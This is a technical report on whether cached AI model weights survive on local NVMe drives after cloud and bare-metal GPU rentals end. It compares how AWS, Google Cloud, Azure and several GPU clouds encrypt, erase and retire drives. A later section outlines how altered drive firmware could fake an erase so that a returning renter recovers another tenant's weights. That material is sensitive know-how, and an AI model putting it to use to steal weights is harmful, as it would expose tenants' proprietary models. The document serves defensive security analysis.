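AWS mentions cryptographic erasure only for stopping, hibernating or terminating an instance. A shutdown from inside the operating system stops or terminates the instance, so it should trigger the same erasure. Automatic recovery and drive failure are less clear, because faulty hardware may be unable to carry out the erasure. AWS doesn't say when it destroys the keys on a server that has failed.

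The same rules apply to virtual machines and bare-metal instances. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains why. AWS servers contain Nitro Cards, small separate computers that handle storage and networking and encrypt the data on local drives. The cards sit between the main processors and the drives whether or not the server is running a hypervisor, the software that divides it into virtual machines, so a bare-metal customer gets the same encryption and has no access to the keys.

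A bare-metal customer on AWS probably can't run a Sanitize command either. AWS's *SSD instance store volumes for EC2 instances* lists the volumes as compliant with version 1.0e of the NVMe specification, and Sanitize wasn't added until version 1.3. AWS tells customers who must follow a particular erasure procedure, such as one based on NIST SP 800-88, that they can run it on EBS, its network storage, but it doesn't say the same about local drives.

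Weights can also survive after the instance ends in a machine image, a saved copy from which a customer can start new instances. Customers can store images of some Linux instances in Amazon S3. These images include the data on the local volumes, and new instances start with that data already in place. Destroying the keys on the original server does not affect this copy. Images that use EBS do not include the local data.

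### How do AWS's keys survive a power failure?

AWS says unencrypted keys exist only in the volatile memory of the Nitro Cards, which loses its contents without power. The cards typically share a power supply with the rest of the server, so a power failure should wipe the keys. Yet AWS also says local data survives a power failure. A protected copy of each key must therefore exist in persistent storage.

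An outside review that AWS commissioned supports this explanation. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, report that the Nitro hardware keeps its keys in encrypted local storage protected by a TPM, a tamper-resistant chip that guards keys. The passage is about network encryption, so it isn't certain that the keys for local drives work the same way.

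To erase the weights, AWS would then have to erase the permanent copy of the key as well as the one in the card's memory. AWS states that nobody can recover the keys afterward, but doesn't explain how it removes the permanent copy. If an old version stayed in flash, the weights would be safe only as long as nobody could get the wrapping key from the TPM.

### What does the next AWS customer see?

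AWS describes how it cleans local volumes in three ways: it "cryptographically erases" every block, it "resets" every block, and it trims volumes that support TRIM before allocating them to a new instance. It doesn't define "reset", and none of the three necessarily means that the flash is erased.

According to Xebia, a technology consultancy, the encrypted data stays on the physical disks after AWS removes the keys. AWS then writes zeros over the first and last bytes of each volume so that the next customer's operating system doesn't mistake the random-looking leftovers for something meaningful. Trimming the whole volume would normally make the rest read as zeros too. In either case, old ciphertext could remain in the chips for a while, so the protection comes from destroying the key.

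Some older AWS instance types, including C3, I2 and X1, have SSDs that don't use NVMe. AWS's page on SSD volumes describes encryption only for the NVMe drives, so weights cached on the older types may not have been encrypted.

### Google Cloud

Google Cloud automatically encrypts its local drives, called Local SSD disks. Customers can't use their own keys. Google's main page on these drives doesn't name the cipher or explain where Google keeps the keys or when it deletes them.

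A programming reference for Google's Kubernetes service fills in part of this. Kubernetes is software for running programs across a cluster of machines. In its vocabulary, a "node" can be a virtual machine, so deleting a node doesn't necessarily mean removing a physical server. According to Google Cloud, there are two ways to encrypt a node's local drives:

- In standard mode, Google's infrastructure manages the keys and deletes them when the customer deletes the node.
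- In ephemeral mode, the node uses a temporary key, and nobody can recover its local data after a crash.

Google uses standard mode unless the customer chooses ephemeral mode. The difference between the modes implies that a standard key can survive a crash, so a copy must exist outside the crashed machine's working memory. Ephemeral mode seems better for secret weights because it leaves one fewer copy of the key to protect, and a lost cache is easy to replace.

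Google preserves local data through reboots and also through live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server. The physical drives stay behind, so Google has to copy the data to drives in the new server. An encrypted copy of the weights may therefore remain on the old server even though the tenant never stopped the instance. Google doesn't describe how it cleans the old drives. Some instances can't migrate live and restart on the same server after maintenance, with their local data intact.

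The tenant also loses the data in several other cases, for example if Google reclaims a spot instance or the tenant turns off billing for the project. After a host error, Google may try to recover the data, and the key must still exist during the attempt. The tenant can set how long Google tries, or skip recovery. If the attempt fails, the instance restarts with blank disks. Google then calls the original data "unrecoverable", but doesn't say whether it has destroyed the key or only stopped trying to read the drive.

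Google Cloud's preview option for preserving local data when a customer stops or suspends an instance creates another copy of the weights. Google Cloud describes the data as "saved to a persistent location", which suggests that it goes to more permanent storage outside the local drives. Cleaning the server doesn't remove that copy.

A tenant could create this copy by accident. Customers can have Google Cloud stop an instance automatically after a set time. When that happens, Google Cloud preserves the local data unless a setting to discard it is true, so a tenant who wants the weights gone should set it to true explicitly.

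### Google's move from overwriting to key destruction

In *The future of media sanitization at Google*, Pescitelli (2025) announced that Google would stop sanitizing its drives by overwriting them, its method for nearly two decades. Starting in November 2025, it would move to relying fully on encryption and destroying the keys. Pescitelli directs information security for Google's data centers.

According to a Google Cloud white paper (2018), Google used to overwrite retired hard drives with zeros and check in several steps that no data remained. It crushed or shredded any drives it couldn't erase.

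Pescitelli says Google made the change because modern drives have become too large and complex for overwriting, and because deleting keys is faster. The old process also wasted hardware, since Google destroyed every device that failed verification, a significant number each year. Google now hopes to reuse more hardware and to recover materials such as the neodymium magnets in old drives.

On flash drives, the new method also covers the spare flash that an overwrite can miss, but it leaves all the ciphertext in place. Someone trying to read a retired drive now only needs a way to decrypt the data, whereas under the old method they also had to find data that the overwrite had missed.

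Pescitelli responds that Google encrypts data in several layers, changes keys repeatedly, and uses "independent verification mechanisms" to check that it has permanently deleted the media encryption keys. Several layers would help if one key survived by mistake, as long as the layers' keys don't all depend on the same secret. Pescitelli doesn't explain who runs the verification or what it examines, so "independent" could mean a separate system within Google.

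The announcement is also weak evidence about what happens between tenants. Pescitelli writes about storage media in general and doesn't mention Local SSD or reusing a server. The 2018 process was for retired drives, and neodymium magnets come from hard disks, not SSDs. Google may have been destroying keys between tenants for years, as its Kubernetes documentation suggests, while still overwriting drives when it retired them. Pescitelli gives no date for completing the change, so drives retired in 2026 could have gone through either process.

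According to the 2018 white paper, most of Google's computing and storage services marked data that customers deleted as available space and overwrote it over time. Removing the data from active systems generally took about two months. This figure describes Google's large shared storage systems, so it may not apply to local drives.

### Microsoft Azure

Azure's newer virtual machines rely on encryption inside the drive. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Temp NVMe disks*, the drive generates a media encryption key for each disk and never reveals it to the server, the customer or Microsoft. The drive encrypts data with XTS-AES-256, AES-256-GCM or a stronger cipher. It destroys the key when the customer deletes the virtual machine.

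Azure's v6 and Lsv4 machines also lock the drive, as follows:

1. Azure generates a secret PIN for each media encryption key and stores it outside the drive.
2. When the virtual machine starts, Azure gives the PIN to the drive.
3. The drive computes a wrapping key from the PIN and uses it to unwrap the media encryption key.
4. When the virtual machine stops, the drive locks. It can't decrypt its own data until it receives the PIN again.

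The drive doesn't store the wrapping key, which avoids the password-check flaw that Meijer and van Gastel found in 2019. A drive pulled from an Azure server while locked should be unreadable without its PIN, even if nobody has erased it.

Azure still depends on the drive's firmware to generate, wrap and destroy the keys correctly, even after Microsoft's change to BitLocker. BitLocker has to work with whatever drive a customer bought, but Microsoft chooses the drives in its own data centers. Customers can't inspect those drives, so they have to trust Microsoft's choice.

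### What if the customer deallocates the machine but doesn't delete it?

The biggest gap in Microsoft's explanation concerns deallocation. Customers often deallocate an idle virtual machine to save money. They give up the physical hardware but keep the machine's settings and network disks, so they can start it again later.

Microsoft says that a deallocated machine starts again with raw NVMe disks, so the customer loses the cached weights. It promises to destroy the encryption key when the customer deletes the machine, but doesn't say what happens to the key at deallocation. If a customer deallocates a machine in March and deletes it in June, the drives could have gone to other customers between those dates.

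Azure presumably changes the key before giving the drives to anyone else, but the next customer seeing raw disks doesn't prove it, because deallocating every address on the drive would also make it look raw. A tenant who wants to rely on the documented key destruction should delete the machine without deallocating it first.

Data on an Azure temporary disk survives a successful ordinary reboot, according to an answer to *Is Azure Temp Storage Located on Same Physical Server the VM Runs*, a question on a Microsoft forum. Redeployment and some maintenance erase access to it. If the server fails, Azure recreates the virtual machine on another server with a new temporary drive, according to an archived Microsoft blog post. The post doesn't cover what happens to the data on the old drive.

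### GPU machines and older disks on Azure

Microsoft says that all local NVMe disks on Azure have built-in encryption by default, but it offers the PIN lock only on the v6 and Lsv4 machines. According to Gomatam (2025) of Microsoft, the Lsv4 machines have up to 23 TB of local NVMe storage. That is about as much as the example node has, but large models usually need GPUs. Microsoft's *Best practices for ephemeral NVMe data disks in Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)* names the ND96isr_H100_v5, which is in neither group, as a GPU machine with local NVMe storage. A tenant who caches weights there can count on the default encryption Microsoft promises, but shouldn't assume that the drives lock when the machine stops.

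Azure's older temporary disks use a different interface, and their encryption can depend on the customer's settings. The encryption that Azure applies automatically to network disks doesn't cover temporary disks or disk caches. Microsoft's training page *Choose the right disk encryption option for Azure VMs* describes a fictional manufacturer where an audit finds unencrypted production data in temporary storage, contrary to the security standard ISO 27001.

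The encryption at host option closes this gap because the physical server encrypts data before writing it to disk. Microsoft's *Use the Azure portal to enable end-to-end encryption using encryption at host* explains that customers must deallocate and restart an existing virtual machine before the option takes effect. Unless the machine already used other encryption, any weights the tenant cached before the restart were written to disk in readable form. The machine may restart on a different server, leaving that disk behind. Turning on the option before caching any weights avoids this problem.

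Encryption at host doesn't protect data from the host itself. Microsoft says this of its confidential virtual machines, which are meant to keep data private even from the provider's own systems. Unless data on the temporary disk is also encrypted inside the virtual machine, the host may be able to access it, and so may an administrator or intruder who controls the host.

Microsoft's general commitments are too vague to settle these questions. Microsoft says it follows "strict standards for deleting data" when customers delete data or leave Azure, and that it physically destroys decommissioned hardware. It doesn't name the deletion standards or mention local drives. In an older, archived post, Microsoft promises that no other customer can gain access to deleted data but acknowledges that the data may still be on the physical disk, which makes this closer to a Clear than a Purge.

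### What have outsiders checked?

NCC Group, a British security consultancy, has reviewed both AWS and Google at their request. Redford and Kuan's AWS review is more relevant because one of the seven claims it examined covers local drives. AWS claimed that its employees have no mechanism for accessing customer content on instance storage, and Redford and Kuan concluded that the Nitro design fully supports this claim.

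They relied mostly on interviews with AWS engineers and on AWS's design documents. They didn't test the system or examine in detail how AWS had implemented it, and they state that they can't guarantee that the implementation matches the design. They would have rejected a claim only if the design failed to support it.

The review also excluded the Nitro Cards, their firmware and physical security. Those cards encrypt the local drives and have to destroy the keys, so the review didn't cover the part that matters most for leftover weights. None of the seven claims concerned key destruction at termination, either. The review is reasonable evidence that AWS designed its servers to keep employees from accessing a weight cache in use, but it provides little evidence about what remains after the instance ends.

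AWS describes the result more broadly. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori wrote that NCC Group had "affirmed our claims". Slides from AWS (2026) still present the 2023 review as independent validation. They also introduce the Nitro Isolation Engine, for which AWS has formally verified the isolation between virtual machines. Formal verification is stronger evidence than interviews, but this verification does not cover erasing drives. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a newer review of AWS that again examined employee access, this time in AWS's Kubernetes service.

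*Confidential Mode for Hyperdisk* (Visinescu, 2024) examines how Google protects the keys for one type of network disk, and doesn't cover local drives. The review took ten person-days, used Google's architecture documents but not source code, and found no problems with how the keys are handled. In that product, the unencrypted keys exist only in special security hardware. Google doesn't say that Local SSD works the same way, so the finding can't be applied to it.

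Microsoft's FAQ on temporary NVMe disks cites no outside review. In a question on Microsoft's forum titled *Complaince or trust certifications to acknowledge this behaviour*, a customer (AzureUser-9588, 2021) quoted Microsoft as following strict standards for "overwriting storage resources before their reuse" and asked which certificate proved it. The customer had found NIST SP 800-88 to support the destruction of old hardware, but nothing to support the overwriting. Microsoft's current commitment no longer mentions overwriting, only "deleting data".

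Audits and certifications offer some reassurance. AWS's *Nitro System security in context*, for example, reports continuous audits and certifications from bodies in many countries. Auditors may well examine sanitization procedures, but a tenant can't learn from a general certificate whether the provider destroyed the keys for six particular drives. On their local storage pages, the three companies don't offer tenants any record of that destruction, such as the certificate NIST recommends.

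An outsider could test part of this by renting an instance, filling its local drives with a known pattern, ending the instance, and searching for the pattern on newly rented instances. This might take many attempts, because the tester couldn't choose which server they got. Finding the pattern would prove a serious failure, but if the search found nothing, that would show only that the next tenant couldn't read it. A surviving key or leftover ciphertext would be invisible from inside the instance, so checking for those would require the provider's cooperation and access to the hardware.

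### How the three compare

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where encryption takes place | Nitro Card | Not specified for Local SSD | Inside the drive on current NVMe machines |
| Who holds the key | The Nitro hardware | Google's infrastructure | The drive; on v6 and Lsv4, Azure also holds the PIN |
| Reboot | Data kept | Data kept | Data normally kept |
| Stop | Key destroyed | Data discarded, or saved elsewhere with the preview option; fate of key not stated | Data lost; drive locks on v6 and Lsv4; fate of key not stated |
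| Hibernate or suspend | Cryptographically erased | Suspended data can be saved elsewhere with the preview option | Not covered in the FAQ |
| Terminate or delete | Key destroyed | Key deleted, according to the Kubernetes documentation | Key destroyed |
| Host failure | Data kept after a power failure, lost after automatic recovery; fate of key not stated | Google may recover the data; otherwise the disks come back blank | New drive if the machine moves to another server; fate of old data not stated |
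| Flash erased as well as key | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Outside review | Design review of employee access, without testing | Network disks only | None cited in the FAQ |

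## What happens between tenants on bare-metal GPU servers?

On a bare-metal server, a previous tenant's model weights usually stay on the drives until the provider cleans them. Good procedures exist, and erasing a modern NVMe drive can take seconds. But common server-management software lets operators skip the erase or use a weaker one, and some GPU clouds describe their practice too vaguely for tenants to know which of these happens.

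### Why bare metal is different

A bare-metal tenant's operating system sends commands straight to the drives, with no hypervisor to give each new customer a blank virtual disk. Even on bare metal, AWS puts its own encryption card between the processors and the drives so it can destroy the keys when the rental ends, but an ordinary server has no such card.

If the provider only installs a fresh operating system for the next customer, most of the old data survives. An operating system takes up perhaps 20 GB, less than 0.1% of the example node's 23 TB. The new tenant could read the old weights from nearly all of the remaining space. A self-encrypting drive doesn't prevent this unless somebody has destroyed the old key.

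Direct access also helps the tenant, who may be able to run a Sanitize command before giving the server back. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation*, part of a guide for cloud operators, describes bare metal as the best isolation available on a node, partly because the operator has much less access to it. Bare metal also has the highest costs, including the cost of sanitizing nodes between customers.

A tenant with full control can also delete or detach a drive's namespaces, which a simple cleaning script doesn't account for. IBM's *Secure data deletion for NVMe drive* warns that its erase procedure misses deleted and detached namespaces, and refers operators to a separate procedure for "stray" namespaces. Weights in a namespace that the tenant deleted could therefore survive an erase that reports success.

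### Earlier leaks between cloud customers

Cloud customers have found data left by previous tenants, although the best-known cases involved virtual servers. In 2012, the British security consultancy Context Information Security reported that it had rented virtual servers from four providers, examined their disks, and found remnants of other customers' data at two of them, Rackspace and VPS.net. Both providers had assigned used disk space to new servers without clearing it first, and both released fixes.

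In December 2013, a customer discovered that DigitalOcean didn't scrub the disks of virtual servers deleted through its API unless the user specifically requested it. DigitalOcean then made scrubbing the default.

In both cases, ordinary read commands were enough to recover the old data. DigitalOcean could already scrub disks, but whether it did depended on a setting that many customers would never have noticed. Bare-metal software today has similar settings, and the provider usually chooses them, not the customer.

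### A complete turnover

NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes the full process in NVIDIA Infra Controller (NICo), open-source software for managing bare-metal servers. NVIDIA's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle* adds some details. The main steps are:

1. **Take back control.** When the tenant releases the server, NICo restarts it into a small operating system of NICo's own. This stops the tenant's software, which might otherwise interfere with the erase.
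2. **Detach the server.** NICo moves the server from the tenant's network to an administrative one. It doesn't report the release as complete until the network card confirms that it has left every tenant network.
3. **Erase the drives.** A program called Scout sends each namespace a Format NVM command with the cryptographic-erase setting. If the drive supports namespace management, Scout then deletes the existing namespaces and creates a new one based on the drive's full capacity.
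4. **Clear the other hardware.** NICo resets the InfiniBand devices, which connect GPU servers to each other. It also checks the setting that tells the server to overwrite its main memory on restart, and clears the TPM on hardware that allows it.
5. **Check the server.** NICo compares the firmware with the versions the operator has approved and checks that the expected parts are present.
6. **Release the server.** NICo marks it as ready. When a new tenant arrives, NICo installs the operating system that tenant has chosen.

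If the NVMe erase fails, NICo puts the server into a failure state and keeps it out of the pool. This is the right default for secret weights, since a provider under pressure to rent out GPUs might otherwise ignore a failed erase. However, NVIDIA's checklist for returning a server to use accepts "an approved exception" in place of a successful erase. Neither the next tenant nor the owner of the weights would know about the exception.

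The drive erase uses Format NVM, which Hatfield lists among the techniques for a Clear, so a provider that has promised a Purge under IEEE 2883 should consider running Sanitize instead. NVIDIA's sequence also doesn't read the drives back afterward, so it relies on each drive's own report of success.

### How much time does cleaning cost?

Deleting and recreating a NICo instance can take more than an hour and a half, according to NVIDIA's *Force deleting and rebuilding NICo hosts*. Tanguy gives two seconds per drive for a crypto erase, so Scout would need 12 seconds to erase the example node's six drives one after another. That is about 0.2% of the total, so skipping only the erase would save a provider almost no time.

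Skipping the whole turnover would save more. Ninety minutes on an eight-GPU node is 12 GPU-hours, or $36 at $3 per GPU-hour. Those 90 minutes are about 0.2% of the available time on a server that changes hands once a month, and 6% on one that changes hands every day. Short rentals therefore give the provider the strongest reason to skip steps, and they also put the most tenants on the same drives.

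NICo lets an operator bypass the cleanup by "force-deleting" a server that is stuck in an error state. This removes the server's records from NICo's database so that NICo can discover it again. NVIDIA warns that the old tenant's operating system may still be running afterward. Its instructions for rebuilding the server include two restarts but no step for erasing the drives. An operator who force-deletes a server that held weights should therefore erase the drives separately before renting it out again.

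### NVIDIA's requirements for its own suppliers

NVIDIA also rents GPU capacity from other cloud companies, and it publishes what it requires of them. In version 2.4 of these requirements, NVIDIA (2026) says that a supplier must:

- encrypt all data at rest, including data on local NVMe drives;
- cryptographically erase every data drive between tenants;
- wipe GPU memory and other memory, and reset the TPM and the BIOS;
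- bring all firmware to a known good state.

NVIDIA's definition of cryptographic erase includes destroying every copy of the keys, so a successful erase command isn't enough if the provider has a backup of them.

These rules bind only companies that supply NVIDIA, although NVIDIA offers them to the rest of the industry as a reference. NVIDIA expects its suppliers to provide the same services to all their customers. It has a test suite for checking compliance, but for requirements without a clear test, it relies on suppliers' self-assessments, followed by a review. Supplying NVIDIA is therefore a good sign, but it doesn't show that a provider erased particular drives.

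### The same job in OpenStack Ironic

OpenStack's *Node cleaning* explains how Ironic, the bare-metal service of this widely used open-source cloud system, prepares a server for its next workload. Many operators use software other than Ironic. The table shows Ironic's options for cleaning NVMe drives.

| Cleaning step | What Ironic does | What the next tenant could read |
|---|---|---|
| Full erase | Uses the drive's own erase command | No old data, if the drive carries out the command |
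| Express erase | Uses the drive's erase command if available, otherwise removes only the metadata | No old data, or nearly all of it |
| Metadata erase | Removes records such as partition tables | Nearly all the old data |
| No cleaning | Nothing | All the old data |

By default, Ironic runs the metadata erase early, so that the server can't restart into its old workload, and then runs a full erase. According to an OpenStack release note, the full erase uses cryptographic erase on NVMe drives that support it and User Data Erase on those that don't. If Ironic can't erase a drive this way, cleaning fails unless an operator has configured Ironic to overwrite the drive instead.

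A metadata erase is tempting because it takes seconds to minutes on any drive, but it doesn't even qualify as a Clear. On the example node, it would destroy the records that describe the combined volume but leave almost all of the 167 GB of weights on each drive. To recover the weights, the next tenant would have to work out how the software had spread the files over the six drives. OpenStack says that recovering data after a metadata erase takes expertise and specialized tools, but anybody able to run a stolen trillion-parameter model can probably find both.

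Some ways of installing or using Ironic nevertheless rely on it:

- Bifrost, a tool for installing Ironic, turns on only metadata cleaning by default. OpenStack's *Merge "Enable metadata cleaning by default"* explains that a full wipe could surprise new users by making their test server unusable for a long time.
- Red Hat's OpenShift, a commercial Kubernetes platform, offers two cleaning settings for bare-metal servers, "disabled" and "metadata". Red Hat's *Expose full secure disk cleaning in BareMetalHost API*, a request to add the full erase for security-conscious providers, has the status "unresolved" and no votes.

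Operators can also replace Ironic's default steps with a "runbook", a list of steps they write themselves. Ironic doesn't check that the runbook erases anything. If the operator allows separate runbooks for individual servers, a server's owner can assign one that does nothing. OpenStack recommends allowing separate runbooks only in trusted environments.

Another risk is that software falls back to a weaker wipe when a secure erase fails. In Launchpad's *Support for NVME secure erase*, a bug report about the server-management program MAAS, a customer complained that MAAS responded to a failed secure erase by filling the drive with zeros. The customer wanted MAAS to mark the server as broken instead, because an SSD might only mark blocks as free when it receives zeros. MAAS later added support for NVMe secure erase.

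A tenant therefore learns very little from a provider's statement that it "uses Ironic" or "cleans nodes automatically". It's better to ask which erase step the provider runs and what happens when that step fails.

### What do GPU clouds say they do?

Lambda rents out private clusters in which each customer gets entire servers and administrator access to the GPU nodes. In its security documentation, Lambda promises to wipe all the cluster's drives at the end of a contract to meet NIST's requirements for a Purge. This is one of the clearest promises among GPU clouds.

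Lambda doesn't name the erase technique it uses. A datasheet for its larger clusters says only that Lambda sanitizes the drives "in accordance with NIST 800-88 guidelines", which also allow a Clear in some cases.

The promise also applies only at the end of the contract. That makes sense when one customer keeps the same hardware, but if different teams use the drives during the contract, the customer has to clean them.

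**Clore** is a marketplace where companies rent out their own servers. Clore's *Bare Metal* requires these hosts to sterilize disks between rentals and log it. But it lists four methods as alternatives, and they are not equivalent.

| Method in Clore's rules | What it does | Old weights in the flash chips |
|---|---|---|
| TRIM | Tells the drive that addresses no longer hold wanted data | May remain; the drive can also ignore the request |
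| blkdiscard | A Linux command that normally sends the same kind of request for a whole drive | May remain, as with TRIM |
| One pass of zeros | Overwrites every address the host can see | May remain in spare flash |
| Secure erase | Runs the drive's own erase command | Erased or left as ciphertext, if the command works |

A host that only trims its drives follows the rules, and its log will show this. Trimming is one of the weakest methods, but it takes a few seconds, while overwriting the drives once with zeros takes about 13 minutes on the example node. If a drive ignores part of a TRIM request, the next renter may be able to read weights.

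Renters on Clore get full administrator access, including to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. Clore's rules require hosts to close administrator access after a rental, but they don't mention restoring the firmware.

CoreWeave says it encrypts its local drives with a key held only in memory, so a restart loses the key and makes the cached data unreadable. Customers have to load their weights again after each restart, but no one has to erase the drives before the next tenant arrives. On AWS, Google Cloud and Nebius, local data normally survives a restart.

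*CoreWeave*, a 2025 review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that CoreWeave also restarts each node over the network into a clean state before giving it to another tenant. A network restart alone wouldn't remove data from the drives, but with CoreWeave's encryption, it should also lose the key.

This works only if the key leaves the server's memory, and it could remain there after a quick restart, which may not cut the power. NVIDIA's turnover procedure includes the memory-overwrite check for this kind of leftover data.

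CoreWeave's local drives form an eight-drive array that mirrors all data. If the example model were spread evenly across such an array, each drive would hold a quarter of the weights, or 250 GB, and a second drive would hold an identical copy. Without encryption, each lost drive would expose more of the model than a drive lost from the example node, which stripes its data across six drives.

CoreWeave doesn't automatically delete every cached file when a program ends. Data in a hostPath storage volume can stay on the node until the customer deletes it, according to CoreWeave's *Local storage*. Other programs on the node might be able to read model weights cached there until the next restart.

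**Nebius and Crusoe** run virtual machines even when one customer has the whole server, according to the SemiAnalysis review. The hypervisor gives them an extra layer of control between the tenant and the hardware, but the physical drives still need cleaning. Nebius says it sanitizes local drives before reusing them, but doesn't specify how. It also promises that nobody can recover deleted data from "Compute disks" and shared file systems. Nebius doesn't treat local SSDs as separate storage resources, so this promise may not cover them.

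### What did SemiAnalysis find in 2026?

From April to July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested GPU clouds for a new edition of its ratings. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes security problems found during in-depth tests of 32 clusters from 25 providers. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs.

The article lists reusing machines between tenants without setting them up again from scratch as a common bad design, and attributes it to a lack of automation for installing hardware settings, firmware and operating systems. It gives no count of how many of the 25 providers do this, and reports no case of weights or other leftover data being found on a used local drive. It is therefore evidence that some providers don't prepare machines properly for the next tenant, but not that weights have leaked as a result.

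In the most serious case, a provider ran several customers' workloads at the same time on shared Kubernetes nodes and moved machines between tenants "without fresh provisioning". Its software was more than two years out of date. Using two accounts they controlled, the testers showed that one tenant could run code in another's environment. The provider eventually fixed the problems.

The provider was using vCluster, software that gives each tenant a separate Kubernetes control system. vCluster's developer responds in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) that the provider's setup went against the developer's explicit recommendations.

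An attacker who can run code in a neighbor's environment may be able to copy the neighbor's cached weights while they are still in use. A provider with excessive access creates the same risk. Nanos and colleagues found that a single provider key gave administrator access to every server in another cluster.

These results may not represent the whole industry. The providers knew about the testing because they had given SemiAnalysis the clusters, and one blamed a misconfiguration on its rush to hand over the machines. Apart from interviews, SemiAnalysis could check only what a customer can see. A customer testing a rented server can find outdated software or an exposed management connection, but can't tell whether the provider destroyed an encryption key after an earlier rental.

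### A second computer on the network card

Many GPU servers have a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. NVIDIA calls its version a BlueField DPU, or data processing unit. Providers use these cards to keep tenants' networks apart, and NVIDIA's recommended design for GPU clouds includes them.

The card's software isn't stored on the server's drives. Nanos and colleagues explain that a provider can erase every drive and reinstall the host's operating system between tenants without changing anything on the card. If a tenant had altered the card's software, the alteration would still be there for the next tenant.

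Whether a tenant can make such a change depends on the card's settings. By default, the server's administrator can install a complete new system on a BlueField card through a connection called RShim. That is reasonable when a company owns the server, but on a rented bare-metal server the tenant is the administrator. NVIDIA also offers a "zero-trust" mode that closes this connection.

Nanos and colleagues checked only a handful of providers for this problem and found at least one server with the RShim connection exposed. They did not demonstrate an attack that survived a change of tenant. They advise providers to close the connection and to reinstall the card's software and firmware between tenants.

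An altered card mainly endangers the next tenant, whose weights are likely to reach the server through it. Encryption between the storage service and the server's own software would limit what the card could read. But if the provider uses the card to encrypt or decrypt stored data, an attacker who controlled the card might be able to read the weights.

### Could altered firmware fake an erase?

To erase a drive, the server's startup firmware loads an operating system that runs a cleaning program. This program sends an erase command to the drive, and the drive's firmware carries it out and reports the result. Someone who altered any of this software could make a failed or skipped erase look successful.

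Altered drive firmware would be especially hard to detect. It could report a successful erase and return zeros for every address while keeping the old pages in the flash. Reading the drive back wouldn't expose this, since the same firmware handles the read commands. One drive in the 2011 tests reported a successful erase with its data intact, presumably because of an ordinary bug, but a deliberate change could have the same effect.

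To steal weights this way, an attacker would have to:

1. rent the server and install altered firmware on its drives;
2. wait for another tenant to cache valuable weights there;
3. rent the same server again after the provider's fake erase, and retrieve the data.

This would be difficult because customers usually can't choose which physical server they get, and drives are generally supposed to reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed. There appears to be no public case of it happening in a GPU cloud. But signature checks can have flaws, and an attacker with enough money could rent many servers in the hope of getting the same one back.

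NVIDIA's *Overview* lists "The machine is untrustworthy" as NICo's first design principle. Before a tenancy begins, NICo locks the BIOS settings and blocks the server's operating system from reaching the baseboard management controller. After the tenancy ends, it checks the firmware again. This approach is sensible because preventing a change is more reliable than detecting it later.

Comparing version numbers catches outdated firmware, but altered firmware could report the expected number. Measured boot provides better evidence. As the server starts, it records a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece of software it loads, and the provider compares the fingerprints with approved values. NICo supports measured boot, but it is off by default. Operators can also run it in a permissive mode, where their own policy determines how to handle the results.

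Reinstalling firmware between tenants is often optional too. NICo's guide calls for it only if the operator's policy requires it, and Ironic skips its firmware-update steps by default. NVIDIA's guidance for operators covers firmware on every device, but NICo's description of its standard firmware inventory lists only UEFI (the modern equivalent of BIOS) and the management controller. A provider should therefore check separately that its procedure covers drive firmware.

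Encrypting the weights before they reach the drive greatly reduces the threat from altered drive firmware. If the drive never receives the key, it can't keep a readable copy, even if it falsely reports an erase. CoreWeave's use of an in-memory key should provide this protection. An attacker would instead have to compromise a part of the server that handles the key or the unencrypted weights, such as the host's startup firmware.

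## What happens to drives that fail or are returned?

A failed drive is the hardest kind to erase because it may not respond to any erase command, even though its flash chips still hold the weights. Failed drives are also normally sent back to the supplier. If the provider or tenant encrypted the weights before writing them to the drive and kept the key elsewhere, destroying the key still protects them. Otherwise, someone may have to destroy the drive. Working drives are much easier to erase before they leave, but studies of second-hand drives show that many sellers don't erase them properly.

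### Why a dead drive can still hold readable weights

An SSD contains a controller, power circuits and flash chips. If the controller or a power circuit fails, the drive stops responding, but the flash chips may be undamaged. A laboratory can then remove the chips and read them directly, as Wei and colleagues did, or try to repair the drive. A repair may give better results because someone reading bare chips has to undo the scrambling and error correction and work out where the firmware put each page, whereas a repaired drive does this itself.

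Operators replace some drives as "failed" because they report too many errors or have switched to read-only mode. Such a drive may still carry out a Sanitize command, so it makes sense to try the command before removing the drive.

Leaving a failed drive on a shelf doesn't erase its data. Dell's *Data Retention Occur with SSD or Nvme Drives* explains that a drive refreshes the charge in its cells while it has power. Without power, the charge fades, but slowly. The industry requires even a fully worn SSD to hold its data for at least three months without power, and a less worn one can hold it far longer.

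Drives fail routinely in a large data center. If a provider runs 1,000 nodes like the example node and 1% of the drives fail each year, it loses 60 drives a year. If each holds 167 GB of weights, about 10 TB of weights leave the servers each year on drives that may be impossible to erase.

### Which keys can the provider still destroy?

Encryption helps with a failed drive only if the provider can still make the key unusable. The table assumes that encryption began before anyone wrote weights to the drive.

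| Who encrypted the weights | What the provider can do after the drive dies | What a laboratory might recover |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Destroy the drive | The weights |
| The drive, with no password | Destroy the drive | The weights, if it can repair the drive |
| The drive, with its key locked by a secret kept outside | Destroy the outside secret | Ciphertext, if the lock is sound |
| The provider's card or the tenant's operating system | Destroy the key in the server | Ciphertext |

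A self-encrypting drive without a password can leave the weights readable after it fails, even if its datasheet lists AES-256 encryption. The only key is inside the drive, and a dead drive can't run a command to delete it. If a technician replaces the broken part, the drive will decrypt the weights for anyone who plugs it in.

Azure's PIN lock relies on a secret kept outside the drive, and AWS's Nitro Cards keep the key out of the drive altogether. In the final version of NIST's guidelines, Chandramouli and Hibbard treat keys managed outside the drive as potentially acceptable for cryptographic erase.

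A tenant who encrypts the example node's combined volume in software may have one key for all six drives. Destroying that key after one drive fails also makes the data on the other five unreadable. With a striped cache, the tenant loses no more usable model files by doing this, because the drive failure has already broken them.

### Warranty exchanges

NVIDIA's *E1.S NVMe Data Drive Replacement* gives the procedure for replacing a failed cache drive in a DGX B300. The customer identifies the drive, requests a new one, powers off the server, swaps the drives, rebuilds the storage volume and returns the failed drive to NVIDIA. The procedure calls for backing up critical data first but has no step for erasing the failed drive or recording its erasure.

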